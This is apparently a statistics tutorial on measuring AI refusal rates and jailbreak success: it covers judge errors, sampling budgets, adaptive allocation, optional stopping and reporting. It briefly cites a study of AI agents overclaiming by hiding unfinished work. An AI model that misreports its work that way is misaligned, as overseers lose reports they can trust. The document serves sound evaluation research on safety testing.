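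The choice of topics can affect the measured rate more than any term in the variance formula. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B complied fully in 5.9% of its responses. Copyright requests made up 112 of the 876 prompts and had a compliance rate of 45.9%. If that figure is for the same model, they account for nearly all of its full compliance. In that case, the overall rate would have been near zero without copyright requests and about 23% if they had made up half the prompts, and either estimate could have had a narrow interval.

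In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) borrow a partial remedy from software engineering. They weight each topic by its share of the operational profile, which is the distribution of requests that a system receives in actual use. They point out that neither Miller's method nor HiBayES does this explicitly. A company with usage logs could weight its refusal rates this way, but it would still need prompts within each topic that resemble the real ones. The weights would also describe ordinary use, which is a poor predictor of what attackers will ask because they look for topics where the model complies.

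## Allow for mistakes by the judge

Collecting more generations narrows the interval but doesn't correct the judge's errors. Suppose a model's true refusal rate on a benchmark is 98%, but the judge mislabels some answers and would report 97.2% in the long run. With 1,000 generations, a 95% interval based on the judge's labels runs from about 96.0% to 98.1%. With 100,000, it runs from 97.1% to 97.3% and excludes the true rate.

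### Sensitivity and specificity

With refusal as the positive label, the judge's sensitivity $q_1$ is the chance that it labels a true refusal as a refusal. Its specificity $q_0$ is the chance that it labels a true non-refusal as a non-refusal. (Papers about attacks usually make harm the positive label, which swaps the two.)

Let $t$ be the true refusal rate and $p$ the rate at which the judge assigns the refusal label. That label goes to the refusals the judge recognizes and to the non-refusals it misses, so

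$$p = q_1 t + (1-q_0)(1-t)$$

With a true rate of 98%, a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 90%, $p$ is 0.9702 + 0.002, or about 97.2%. In 1,000 outputs, the expected counts are:

| | Judged a refusal | Judged a non-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| True refusals | 970 | 10 |
| True non-refusals | 2 | 18 |

The overall rate is off by only 0.8 points, but 10 of the 28 apparent non-refusals, about a third, are refusals that the judge misclassified. Specificity is lower than sensitivity, at 90%, but it accounts for only two errors because there are so few non-refusals to misclassify. When a model refuses nearly everything, a small loss of sensitivity causes most of the errors.

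### Recover the true rate

Solving the equation for $t$ gives the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

$$t = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, this is 0.8722/0.89, or 98%. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small $J$ magnifies every error in the numerator. The formula can also give impossible rates. If the same judge labeled 995 of 1,000 outputs as refusals, the corrected rate would be 100.6%.

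A tester has to estimate $q_1$ and $q_0$ from a calibration set, a set of outputs that people and the judge have both labeled. Suppose the set contains 100 true refusals and 50 true non-refusals, and the judge labeled 99 of the refusals and 45 of the non-refusals correctly. With uniform priors, the posteriors are Beta(100, 2) for sensitivity and Beta(46, 6) for specificity.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators*, draw the two error rates and the judged rate from separate Beta posteriors and put each draw through the formula. In this example, about a fifth of the draws would land above 100%. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, avoid this by giving the true rate its own prior between 0 and 1. The code below fits their model by weighting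 draws:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import binom
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

N = 1_000_000
true = rng.beta(1, 1, N)              # true refusal rate
sens = rng.beta(1 + 99, 1 + 1, N)     # 99 of 100 refusals recognized
spec = rng.beta(1 + 45, 1 + 5, N)     # 45 of 50 non-refusals recognized

judged = sens * true + (1 - spec) * (1 - true)
w = binom.pmf(972, 1000, judged)      # 972 of 1,000 judged refusals
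keep = rng.choice(N, 10_000, p=w / w.sum())
low, high = np.percentile(true[keep], [2.5, 97.5])
```

The interval runs from about 96% to 99.9%. In simulations with about a million data sets, Flor and colleagues found that their Bayesian intervals had the right coverage, while most traditional intervals had coverage that was much too low.

### The calibration set is usually the bottleneck

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use the Rogan-Gladen formula with a confidence interval that covers both sources of uncertainty. The interval adapts the one traditional-style method that did well in Flor and colleagues' test, and for the example it runs from 95.6% to 100%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 judged outputs and 200 calibration labels. The uncorrected interval almost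 never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. Coverage of the corrected interval was close to 95% throughout.

With $n$ judged outputs, $m_1$ labeled refusals and $m_0$ labeled non-refusals, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + t^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1} + (1-t)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right]$$

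In the example, the first term supplies 22% of the variance and the calibration set supplies the other 78%, nearly all of it through the sensitivity. (For a fixed list of prompts, the first term is at most this large, so the calibration set's share could be even higher.)

| Change to the example | Standard deviation of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 points |
| Unlimited judged outputs | 1.1 |
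| 1,000 labeled refusals instead of 100 | 0.7 |
| A person checks the 28 apparent non-refusals | 0.5 |

The improvement in the last row takes the least work by far. Checking 28 outputs by hand removes the false alarms and leaves about 18 real non-refusals. Dividing 18 by the judge's specificity of 0.9 allows for the non-refusals it missed and gives 20 in 1,000.

Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between the two groups. For 150 labels, the rule would assign about 138 to refusals and 12 to non-refusals, which lowers the standard deviation from 1.24 to 1.12 points.

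### Why one calibration set may not serve two models

A model that refuses 98% of the time produces 50 non-refusals in about 2,500 outputs. Few testers will read that many, so they will probably take non-refusals from another model. Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works with any mix of refusals and non-refusals in the calibration set, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same there as in the test.

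That condition often fails when the outputs come from different models. Suppose models A and B both refuse 98% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 99% for A, which refuses in one sentence, and 96% for B, which refuses with a long explanation of the topic. The judged rates are 97.2% and 94.3%. Correcting both with A's calibration set gives 98% and 94.7%. The correction increases the apparent difference between two equally safe models from 2.9 to 3.3 points because the formula also divides the error by $J$.

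Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much worse cases on exam questions, where the judge marked answers right or wrong. On biology questions, the small open model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen on the raw labels. Correcting both models with one shared calibration set widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's.

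Fiedler recommends estimating $J$ separately for each model and checking whether the difference is close to zero. Here the check would have given a clear warning, but it can also miss problems. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Checking also requires human labels for both models, so much of the labeling that sharing would avoid has to be done anyway.

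Equal accuracy on both models' outputs is not enough either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems but reports attack success rates of 46% and 60%, although the true rate is 50% for both. The reported rates differ because the judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more successful attacks on the other. Earlier researchers had noticed uneven errors in real evaluations, where their judges often mistook one safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

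### Prediction-powered inference

Another method needs neither sensitivity nor specificity. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), a person labels a random sample of the same outputs that the judge is scoring, and the tester corrects the judge's overall rate by the average disagreement:

$$\hat t = \hat p_{\text{all}} + (\text{human rate} - \text{judged rate})_{\text{sample}}$$

Suppose the judge's labels give an overall refusal rate of 97.2%. In a random sample of 150 outputs, the judge labels 146 as refusals and a human labels 147. Adding the difference, 1/150, raises the estimate to 97.9%.

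A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate in the sample and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judged rate overall and the judged rate in the sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise as any standard method can be. Their variance formulas give these figures for the example:

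| Method, with 150 random human labels | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.1 points |
| PPI | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 0.8 |

Using only the 150 human labels works nearly as well as PPI. The large-sample formulas also understate the uncertainty here. The human and the judge have a 17% chance of agreeing on all 150 outputs, in which case PPI would make no correction and estimate the correction's variance as zero. The Wald interval fails in the same way when it has zero width after ten refusals in ten.

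PPI requires a random sample. If a tester used the earlier calibration set of 100 refusals and 50 non-refusals, the judge would find 104 refusals where people found 100. PPI would subtract 4/150 and report 94.5%, further from the truth than the uncorrected 97.2%. For the same reason, PPI needs new human labels for each model. Fiedler shows that adjusting PPI++ to reuse one model's labels for another turns it into Rogan-Gladen, which can also be biased when the judge's error rates differ between the models.

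PPI++ is better when people can label a random sample from each model. Rogan-Gladen is useful when non-refusals are too rare to appear in such a sample, provided the tester has checked that the judge handles the borrowed outputs the same way.

### How accurate the judges are

A sensitivity of 99% is optimistic for a judge of answers to adversarial prompts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 answers to disguised harmful requests. The best judge, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the answers and counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. JailbreakBench's judge did worst on a combined measure of false alarms and misses. The 400 answers came from the developers of JADES, which might have favored it, but JADES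 also came first on a second set from a different group.

If a model's true refusal rate were 98% and a judge mislabeled 5.8% of its refusals as non-refusals, about three quarters of the apparent non-refusals would actually be refusals, even if the judge caught every real non-refusal. Plain refusals are probably easier to recognize than failed attacks, which include rambling, useless answers. But a human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the judge labeled many refusals as compliance and few compliant answers as refusals.

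*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy. It compares four judges with 6,642 human labels and finds them only slightly better than chance on average. However, people labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. The results therefore describe the hard cases and would be far too pessimistic for a whole benchmark. They are still good evidence that accuracy varies with the model being judged. On plain harmful requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of the flagged answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous but mostly wrong, so agreement among judges doesn't guarantee accuracy.

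### Judges that change their verdicts

A judge with 99% sensitivity might always misread the same 1% of refusals, perhaps because of their style, or it might have a 1% chance of misreading any refusal each time it sees one. Suppose a model always refuses all 100 prompts in a benchmark. Under the first kind of judge, the model can appear to refuse 99 prompts every time and the remaining prompt never. Under the second, it appears to refuse every prompt with a probability of 99%.

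The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects the average in both cases, but it can't correct the minimum or the threshold count, because the error rate on a particular prompt may differ from the average. Taking the majority of three verdicts cuts the variable judge's error rate from 1% to 0.03%, but repeated judging doesn't change the consistent judge's errors.

If the judge can give different verdicts on the same output, $\theta_m$ averages over those verdicts as well as over the outputs. As Kher and colleagues point out, $\theta_m$ then describes the whole evaluation pipeline and not the model alone. The Beta update still works when the judge labels each new output once, but judging one output ten times doesn't give ten observations of the model.

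How much repeated verdicts vary depends on the judge and the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and its verdicts were unanimous in 91.1% of cases. Preferences were less stable in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), where two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, and an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority. Because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs, some of these reversals may reflect a bias toward one position. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it.

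A judge that scores consistently can still be a poor judge. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small judges that scored every answer three times. One repeated its scores 97.3% of the time and the other 92.3%, but the more consistent judge agreed less well with people.

### Preferences may have no true label

The Irvine group's interval of 51% to 53% on MT-Bench is for the win rate as judged by GPT-4.1 mini. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity for human preferences were both 70%, a judged win rate of 52% would correspond to a human win rate of 55%, ignoring ties. If they were 75% and 65%, the human win rate would be 42.5%, and the other model would be ahead.

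Those error rates are realistic. Chen and colleagues compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, with human votes on Claude Opus 4 and three rival models. $J$ ranged from 0.14 to 0.46, and the newer judge was not always better. With about 40 to 50 votes for calibration, the 90% Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful, while the PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide. In a similar test by Lee and colleagues, none of seven judges was accurate enough for their corrected estimate to beat counting the human votes.

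One difficulty is that people disagree. Gao and colleagues assume that an "average human expert" exists, and Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disputes. These assumptions are usually reasonable for refusals, apart from partial answers. But when 60% of people prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other, a judge can choose either without making a mistake.

Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every pair, and the majority prefers model A's answer in 80% of them. A then gets 56% of the votes. A judge that always sides with the majority gives A a win rate of 80%. Measured against individual votes, this judge has a sensitivity of 86%, a specificity of 27% and a $J$ of only 0.13.

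A tester therefore has to choose whether to estimate the share of votes that A would get or the share of pairs on which most people prefer A. PPI can estimate the share of votes from one vote on each of a random sample of pairs, and it doesn't need a true label. Estimating the share of pairs requires several votes per pair, because a tester can't tell from one vote whether most people prefer A, just as one generation isn't enough to tell how often a model refuses a prompt.

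## Choose how many generations to make and where

A tester should decide what to claim before choosing how many generations to make, because different claims about the same benchmark need very different numbers. If a model refuses about 98% of the time on 100 prompts, 800 generations are enough to estimate the average to within one percentage point, using the pooled interval because independent priors would shift the average. But to support the claim that every one of the 100 prompts has a refusal probability above 95%, a tester with uniform priors needs at least 5,800 generations, even if the model refuses every time.

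### How many generations one prompt needs

Suppose the model refuses a prompt all $n$ times. Under a uniform prior the posterior is Beta$(n+1, 1)$, and the probability that $\theta$ exceeds a level $\nu$ is $1-\nu^{n+1}$. This reaches 95% when

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln \nu} - 1$$

For $\nu = 0.95$ the right-hand side is 57.4, so the tester needs 58 refusals. The Jeffreys prior has no such simple formula, but a short search works for any Beta prior and any number of failures:

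```python
from scipy.stats import beta

def needed(level, a, b, failures=0, prob=0.95):
    n = failures
    while beta.sf(level, a + n - failures, b + failures) < prob:
        n += 1
    return n

needed(0.95, 1, 1)        # 58
needed(0.95, 0.5, 0.5)    # 38
```

| Level to exceed | Uniform, no failures | Jeffreys, no failures | Uniform, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28 | 18 | 45 |
| 95% | 58 | 38 | 92 |
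| 99% | 298 | 191 | 472 |

The Clopper-Pearson limit requires one more refusal than the uniform prior at each level. The Jeffreys prior requires about a third fewer, but only because it places more probability on values of $\theta$ near 1 before any data are seen.

These figures are minimums. A prompt with a true refusal probability of 98% has only a 31% chance of producing 58 refusals in a row. The tester should plan for about 230 generations to have an 80% chance of showing that this prompt's refusal probability exceeds 95%. The 95% posterior probability also applies to each prompt separately. With independent uniform priors, being 95% sure that all 100 prompts have refusal probabilities above 95% takes 147 refusals in a row on each, or 14,700 generations in total.

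### When more prompts are worth more

For a claim about new prompts, the tester can spend money on either prompts or generations. Write $w$ for the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $V$ for the variance of $\theta$ between prompts, so that the variance of the average is $(V + w/n)/M$. If each prompt costs $c_p$ to write and check, and each generation costs $c_g$, a budget of $B$ pays for $M = B/(c_p + nc_g)$ prompts. The variance becomes

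$$\frac{(V + w/n)(c_p + nc_g)}{B}, \quad \text{which is smallest at} \quad n^* = \sqrt{\frac{w\,c_p}{V\,c_g}}$$

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) give this formula in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. If suitable prompts are free, the best choice is one generation for each of as many prompts as possible. In Larsen's refusal data, $w/V$ was at most about 0.32, so if a new prompt costs as much as 100 generations, the best number of generations per prompt is at most about six. For the MT-Bench comparison, with the spread assumed earlier, it would be about 11.

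Even unlimited repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of only $1 + w/V$. Zhou and colleagues measured this limit by running 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. The median was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow a typical model's interval by 14%, and by 23% for the model that benefited most. About 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, which left little variation to average out. They used a temperature of 0.3, and the limit would probably be higher at a temperature of 1.

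A tester who doesn't know $w$ and $V$ can first run two or three generations per prompt. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a pilot of this size predicted the ceiling on other problems with an average error of about 0.2, which is accurate enough to distinguish a ceiling of 1.3 from one of 2.3. More precision would help little, because the variance changes slowly around the best $n$. If each problem had cost ten times the amount that made five runs ideal, using five would have widened the interval by only 1.3%.

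### Adaptive allocation as a bandit problem

Generating the same number of responses for every prompt is often wasteful when the claim is about the threshold count. For example, ten generations without a refusal are enough to conclude that a prompt's refusal probability is below 80%.

Kher and colleagues treat the choice of the next prompt as a multi-armed bandit problem. Each prompt is an arm, and pulling it means generating and judging one response. The reward is the fall in the posterior variance of the threshold count. This variance is $\sum p_m(1-p_m)$, where $p_m$ is the probability that prompt $m$ exceeds the threshold, so a new label changes only that prompt's term.

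Suppose the threshold is 80%, the priors are uniform, and each of three prompts has had ten generations.

| Refusals | Probability above 80% | Variance now | Expected variance after one more | Expected fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 91% | 0.079 | 0.075 | 0.003 |
| 8 of 10 | 38% | 0.236 | 0.226 | 0.010 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.002% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The prompt with eight refusals has a posterior mean of 9/12, so the model has a 75% chance of refusing next time. A refusal would raise the probability that the refusal rate exceeds 80% from 38% to 44%, and the variance from 0.236 to 0.247. A non-refusal would lower the probability to 21% and the variance to 0.163. The expected variance after one more generation is therefore 0.75 × 0.247 + 0.25 × 0.163, or 0.226.

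This prompt has the largest expected fall, so it gets the next generation. If the model complies, the total variance drops from 0.315 to 0.242. If it refuses, the total rises slightly, to 0.325. A single label can leave the tester less certain than before, but with the posterior mean as the chance of refusal, the expected change is never an increase. After the update, the tester recalculates the table and chooses again. The calculation in code is:

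```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.stats import beta

a, b, level = 1, 1, 0.8
r, n = np.array([10, 8, 2]), np.array([10, 10, 10])

def variance(r, n):
    p = beta.sf(level, a + r, b + n - r)
    return p * (1 - p)

def expected_fall(theta):
    return (variance(r, n) - theta * variance(r + 1, n + 1)
            - (1 - theta) * variance(r, n + 1))

mean = (a + r) / (a + b + n)
next_prompt = np.argmax(expected_fall(mean))    # 1: the prompt with 8 of 10
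```

Kher and colleagues call this rule "greedy", but "highest-gain rule" avoids confusion with greedy decoding, which is unrelated. They also tested Thompson sampling, which replaces each posterior mean with a random draw from that prompt's posterior. In the code, `mean` becomes `np.random.default_rng().beta(a + r, b + n - r)`. With random draws, a generation sometimes goes to a prompt that doesn't currently look the most useful, which protects against relying too much on early results.

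### How much adaptive allocation saved

The tests covered MT-Bench, JailbreakBench and the two benchmarks for AI agents, ALFWorld and GAIA. GPT-5.4 mini attempted the 15 ALFWorld tasks and GPT-5.4 nano answered the 27 GAIA questions. For both agent benchmarks, $\theta_m$ is the probability of success and the threshold was 90%.

The agents' results varied enough to make repetition useful. The greedy-decoding run produced 17 correct answers on GAIA, but the most probable number of questions with a success probability above 90% was only six. On ALFWorld, the posterior gave a 90% probability that even the hardest task had a success rate of at least 3%.

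To avoid generating new responses for every run, Kher and colleagues generated a pool of responses for each prompt and drew from it in 1,000 simulated runs per allocation rule. They used Jeffreys priors throughout. The highest-gain rule needed 43% to 44% fewer generations than equal allocation on the two agent benchmarks and over 50% fewer on MT-Bench. On GAIA, for example, the average error in the threshold count fell to half a question after about 8 generations per question, compared with 14 under equal allocation. Thompson sampling also needed fewer generations than equal allocation but slightly more than the highest-gain rule, so its extra exploration gave no net benefit.

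On JailbreakBench there was no saving at the 95% threshold. An appendix gives the savings of the highest-gain rule at other thresholds:

| Threshold | GAIA | ALFWorld | MT-Bench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 84% |
| 70% | 47% | 27% | 52% | 70% |
| 80% | 40% | 20% | 60% | 54% |
| 95% | 67% | 40% | 74% | 0% |

Here the saving is the reduction in the budget needed to match equal allocation's final accuracy. At the thresholds used in the main experiments, the savings were 40% on GAIA, 47% on ALFWorld and 48% on MT-Bench, close to the headline figures. At a 90% threshold, the highest-gain rule never reached and maintained that accuracy on MT-Bench or JailbreakBench, so although savings are common, a tester can't count on them at every threshold.

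### Why JailbreakBench was an exception

The exception occurs because GPT-4o mini refuses almost every time. Under the Jeffreys prior, nine refusals in a row give a 95% probability that a prompt's refusal rate exceeds 80%, but it takes 38 to give the same probability that the rate exceeds 95%. At the 80% threshold, the rule soon finishes with the easy prompts and can spend the remaining generations on the few doubtful ones. At the 95% threshold, it can't do this because the prompts that were easy at 80% are still doubtful.

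The three-prompt example shows the same reversal. When the threshold is raised to 95%, the expected fall is 0.009 for the prompt with ten refusals in ten and less than 0.0001 for the prompt with eight in ten. If 95 of 100 prompts have a perfect record, a rule that keeps choosing among those 95 is nearly the same as equal allocation.

The rules also kept selecting two JailbreakBench prompts, and Kher and colleagues had to generate 200 extra responses for each. This can happen when a refusal probability is very close to the threshold. Establishing that a prompt with a refusal probability of 94% is below 95% takes about 1,500 generations, and few decisions depend on the answer, so a tester may want to cap the number of generations per prompt.

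A more serious problem for safety testing is that the highest-gain rule makes very few generations for a prompt on which the model always complies. At a 95% threshold, one early non-refusal makes it very unlikely that a prompt exceeds the threshold, so the rule moves on. A prompt with a refusal probability of 98% can also produce a non-refusal on its first generation, and its posterior mean under the Jeffreys prior would then stay at 25% until the rule came back to it. Generations allocated this way suit the threshold count but are a poor basis for estimating the average or finding the worst prompt. For those, the tester should use a reward based on the quantity of interest or make a separate set of generations.

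### What the savings measure

Kher and colleagues measured error against the posterior they would have reached using every stored generation. The savings therefore reflect how quickly each rule approaches that posterior, which depends partly on the prior. As a check, they compared the estimates with the number of prompts whose observed rate in the full pool was above the threshold, a count that requires no prior.

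The next table divides equal allocation's average error by the highest-gain rule's, after ten generations per prompt. A ratio of 1 means no advantage.

| Benchmark | Error against the full-data posterior | Error against the prior-free count |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| JailbreakBench | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| ALFWorld | 3.01 | 1.02 |
| GAIA | 3.40 | 1.11 |

The threefold advantage on the agent benchmarks almost disappears when it is measured against the prior-free count. Kher and colleagues reply that this count is noisy because it comes from only 20 generations per task. Even with all the data, the count differs from the posterior's expected count by 1.42 on GAIA and 0.32 on ALFWorld, and no allocation rule can remove that difference.

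This plausibly explains the small ratios, but it doesn't show whether the adaptive rule gets closer to the truth on these benchmarks or only closer to a posterior that could be off by a question or more. MT-Bench provides better evidence because it had 100 stored generations per prompt and the adaptive rule's advantage was about the same against either reference.

Unsampled prompts don't seem to explain the results. The highest-gain rule had sampled every prompt at least once by the time the budget reached an average of two generations per prompt (four on JailbreakBench). With a smaller budget, the estimates for some prompts come from the prior alone.

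### Sample two models together

Running the adaptive rule separately for models A and B can bias the comparison, because the two models get different numbers of generations on the same prompt. Kher and colleagues avoid this by adding the two models' expected reductions in variance for each prompt, choosing the prompt with the highest total, and sampling both models on it. This total is the right reward for the comparison because the variance of the difference between the two threshold counts is the sum of their variances.

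They tested the rule on 50 simulated prompts with a threshold of 90%. Both models almost always failed on 34 prompts and almost always succeeded on six. On the other ten, model A succeeded 60% of the time and model B 99%, so B was truly ahead by ten prompts.

| Generations per model | Equal allocation | Joint rule | Separate adaptive rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73.5% | 84.1% | 91.8% |
| 50 | 93.9% | 99.4% | 99.8% |

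The figures are the share of 1,000 simulated runs in which each method picked the better model. The separate rules picked correctly most often, so the reason to use the joint rule is fairness between the models. With 25 generations each, the separate rules gave both models the same allocation in only 6% of runs. The simulation was also easy, because the models differed by 39 points on the prompts that mattered. Comparing two models that perform similarly on most prompts would take far more data.

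### What happens when the data decide when to stop

The posterior formula stays the same even if an adaptive rule chooses prompts based on earlier results, or a tester stops as soon as the results look convincing. The probability of the full record is a product of two kinds of factors: the chance of each label, which is $\theta$ or $1-\theta$, and the chance that the tester chose to continue with that prompt, given the labels already seen. The second kind doesn't contain $\theta$, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Statisticians call this the stopping rule principle, and *Bayesian sequential analysis of adverse events with binary data* (2025) applies it to the same Beta posterior.

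A fixed-sample confidence interval has no such protection. Its coverage is an average over all the counts that could occur when the number of generations is fixed in advance. If the tester checks the results after every generation and stops when they look favorable, the probabilities of those counts change, so the calculated coverage no longer applies.

The posterior formula still holds, but it does not give how often the tester will be wrong for a given true value. Suppose a tester with a uniform prior stops and declares success as soon as the posterior probability that $\theta > 0.95$ reaches 95%. The earliest this can happen is after 58 generations with no failures, 92 with one, 123 with two, or 152 with three. If the true value is just below 95%, a tester who looks only once, after 58 generations, wrongly declares success 5% of the time. One who checks throughout and gives up after 152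 does so 11% of the time, and a longer test would raise this further.

In *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026) simulated comparisons between two identical versions of a product. They checked the results after every observation, up to 5,000 per version, and stopped once the posterior probability that the new version was better passed 95%. With a flat prior, the new version was wrongly declared better in 30% of the simulations.

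These results contradict only one meaning of the claim that Bayesian analysis allows early stopping. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald, 2018) separates three: the posterior doesn't depend on the stopping rule, posterior probabilities are correct on average, and the error rate stays under control. The first holds for the Beta model, and so does the second if the refusal probabilities really come from the prior. For example, if those probabilities were drawn from a uniform distribution, at least 95% of the prompts that our tester declares successful would truly exceed the threshold. But the error rate does not stay under control, as the 11% shows.

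De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, argue that being correct on average over the prior is of limited use when the prior is a convenient default that nobody believes. The objection applies strongly to independent Jeffreys priors on 100 prompts, which can assign almost no probability to an ordinary benchmark result.

### Intervals that stay valid at any stopping time

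The frequentist solution is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every generation. With at least 95% probability, all the intervals in a 95% confidence sequence contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the last interval still has at least 95% coverage.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show how to build one from any Bayesian posterior. The interval contains the values of $\theta$ at which the prior density divided by the posterior density is less than 20 (for 95% coverage). With a Beta prior, this ratio is

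$$\frac{B(a+r,\ b+n-r)}{B(a,b)\,\theta^r(1-\theta)^{n-r}}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. At the true $\theta$, the ratio starts at 1 and its expected value never changes. A result called Ville's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The guarantee holds for any prior that gives weight to every possible value, and a badly chosen prior only makes the interval wider.

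Being free to stop at any time requires a wider interval. After seven refusals in ten, the sequence built from a uniform prior gives 27% to 96%, while the equal-tailed credible interval is 39% to 89%. If the model never fails, the sequence's lower limit passes 95% after 158 generations, compared with 58 for the ordinary posterior. Building the sequence from the Jeffreys prior reduces the 158 to 116. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) describes this kind of test, in which the tester declares a probability "practically one" once the whole interval lies above a chosen level. The chance of ever declaring this wrongly is at most 5%.

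Simpler formulas can be much more expensive. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses the observed rate plus or minus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

which is also valid at any stopping time. But its width ignores how little the labels vary when $\theta$ is near 1. With no failures at all, its lower limit takes about 4,200 generations to reach 95%.

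A confidence sequence for one prompt remains valid when an adaptive rule sets the number of generations for that prompt. To cover 100 prompts at once, the tester can raise the cutoff from 20 to 2,000. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) extends the method to more than two outcomes, as needed for preferences with ties. Alternatively, the tester can explore adaptively, then fix a number of new generations in advance and base the final claim only on those.

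### Methods that skip some prompts

Two other methods from 2026 save money by testing a new model on only part of a benchmark and using earlier models' results to predict the rest. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, build confidence sequences for the average score that remain valid even when the predictions are poor. They used synthetic benchmarks of 500 questions to compare several rules for choosing the next question. No rule was best in every case, and choosing at random was often competitive.

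Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) are more positive about active selection in *BayesAME*. Their method chooses the question expected to reduce uncertainty most. It stops when the estimate has settled and its 95% credible interval is narrower than the user's limit. It usually beat random choice on seven real benchmarks when the earlier models' results differed enough between questions, and it switched to random choice when they didn't.

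Neither method measures how often the same prompt gives different results. *BayesAME* treats each question's score as fixed, so its interval shrinks to zero width once the model has answered every question. For the leaky model, the interval would have zero width after a single run, even though the next run's score would typically differ by a point or two. These methods suit large capability benchmarks, where one answer per question is already expensive.

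## Report the result and check one reported by others

A reader who sees only "97% refused, 95% interval 96.4% to 97.5%" cannot tell which version of the model the tester used, whether it had a system prompt, or whether the interval covers new prompts. Developers differ widely in how much of this they publish.

### What developers publish

Developers usually report safety tests in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives some details of the harmful-request test that produced the rates of 94.67% and 99.53%. The prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model answered with reasoning on and without the extra safeguards, such as real-time monitoring, that Anthropic adds in production.

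Each rate has a margin, ±0.73 points for the first and ±0.08 for the second. The results table doesn't include the number of prompts, the number of generations per prompt, or a definition of the margins. The margins look like normal approximations, because the interval for child-safety requests, 99.90% ± 0.15%, extends past 100%, and rates of exactly 0% or 100% have no margin.

OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives neither the number of requests nor an interval for either figure. A Wilson interval for 91.5% would run from 87% to 95% with 200 requests and from 90% to 93% with 2,000. The improvement over 59% is clear in both cases, but with 200 requests the test could not reliably distinguish Astra from a successor that refused 94%.

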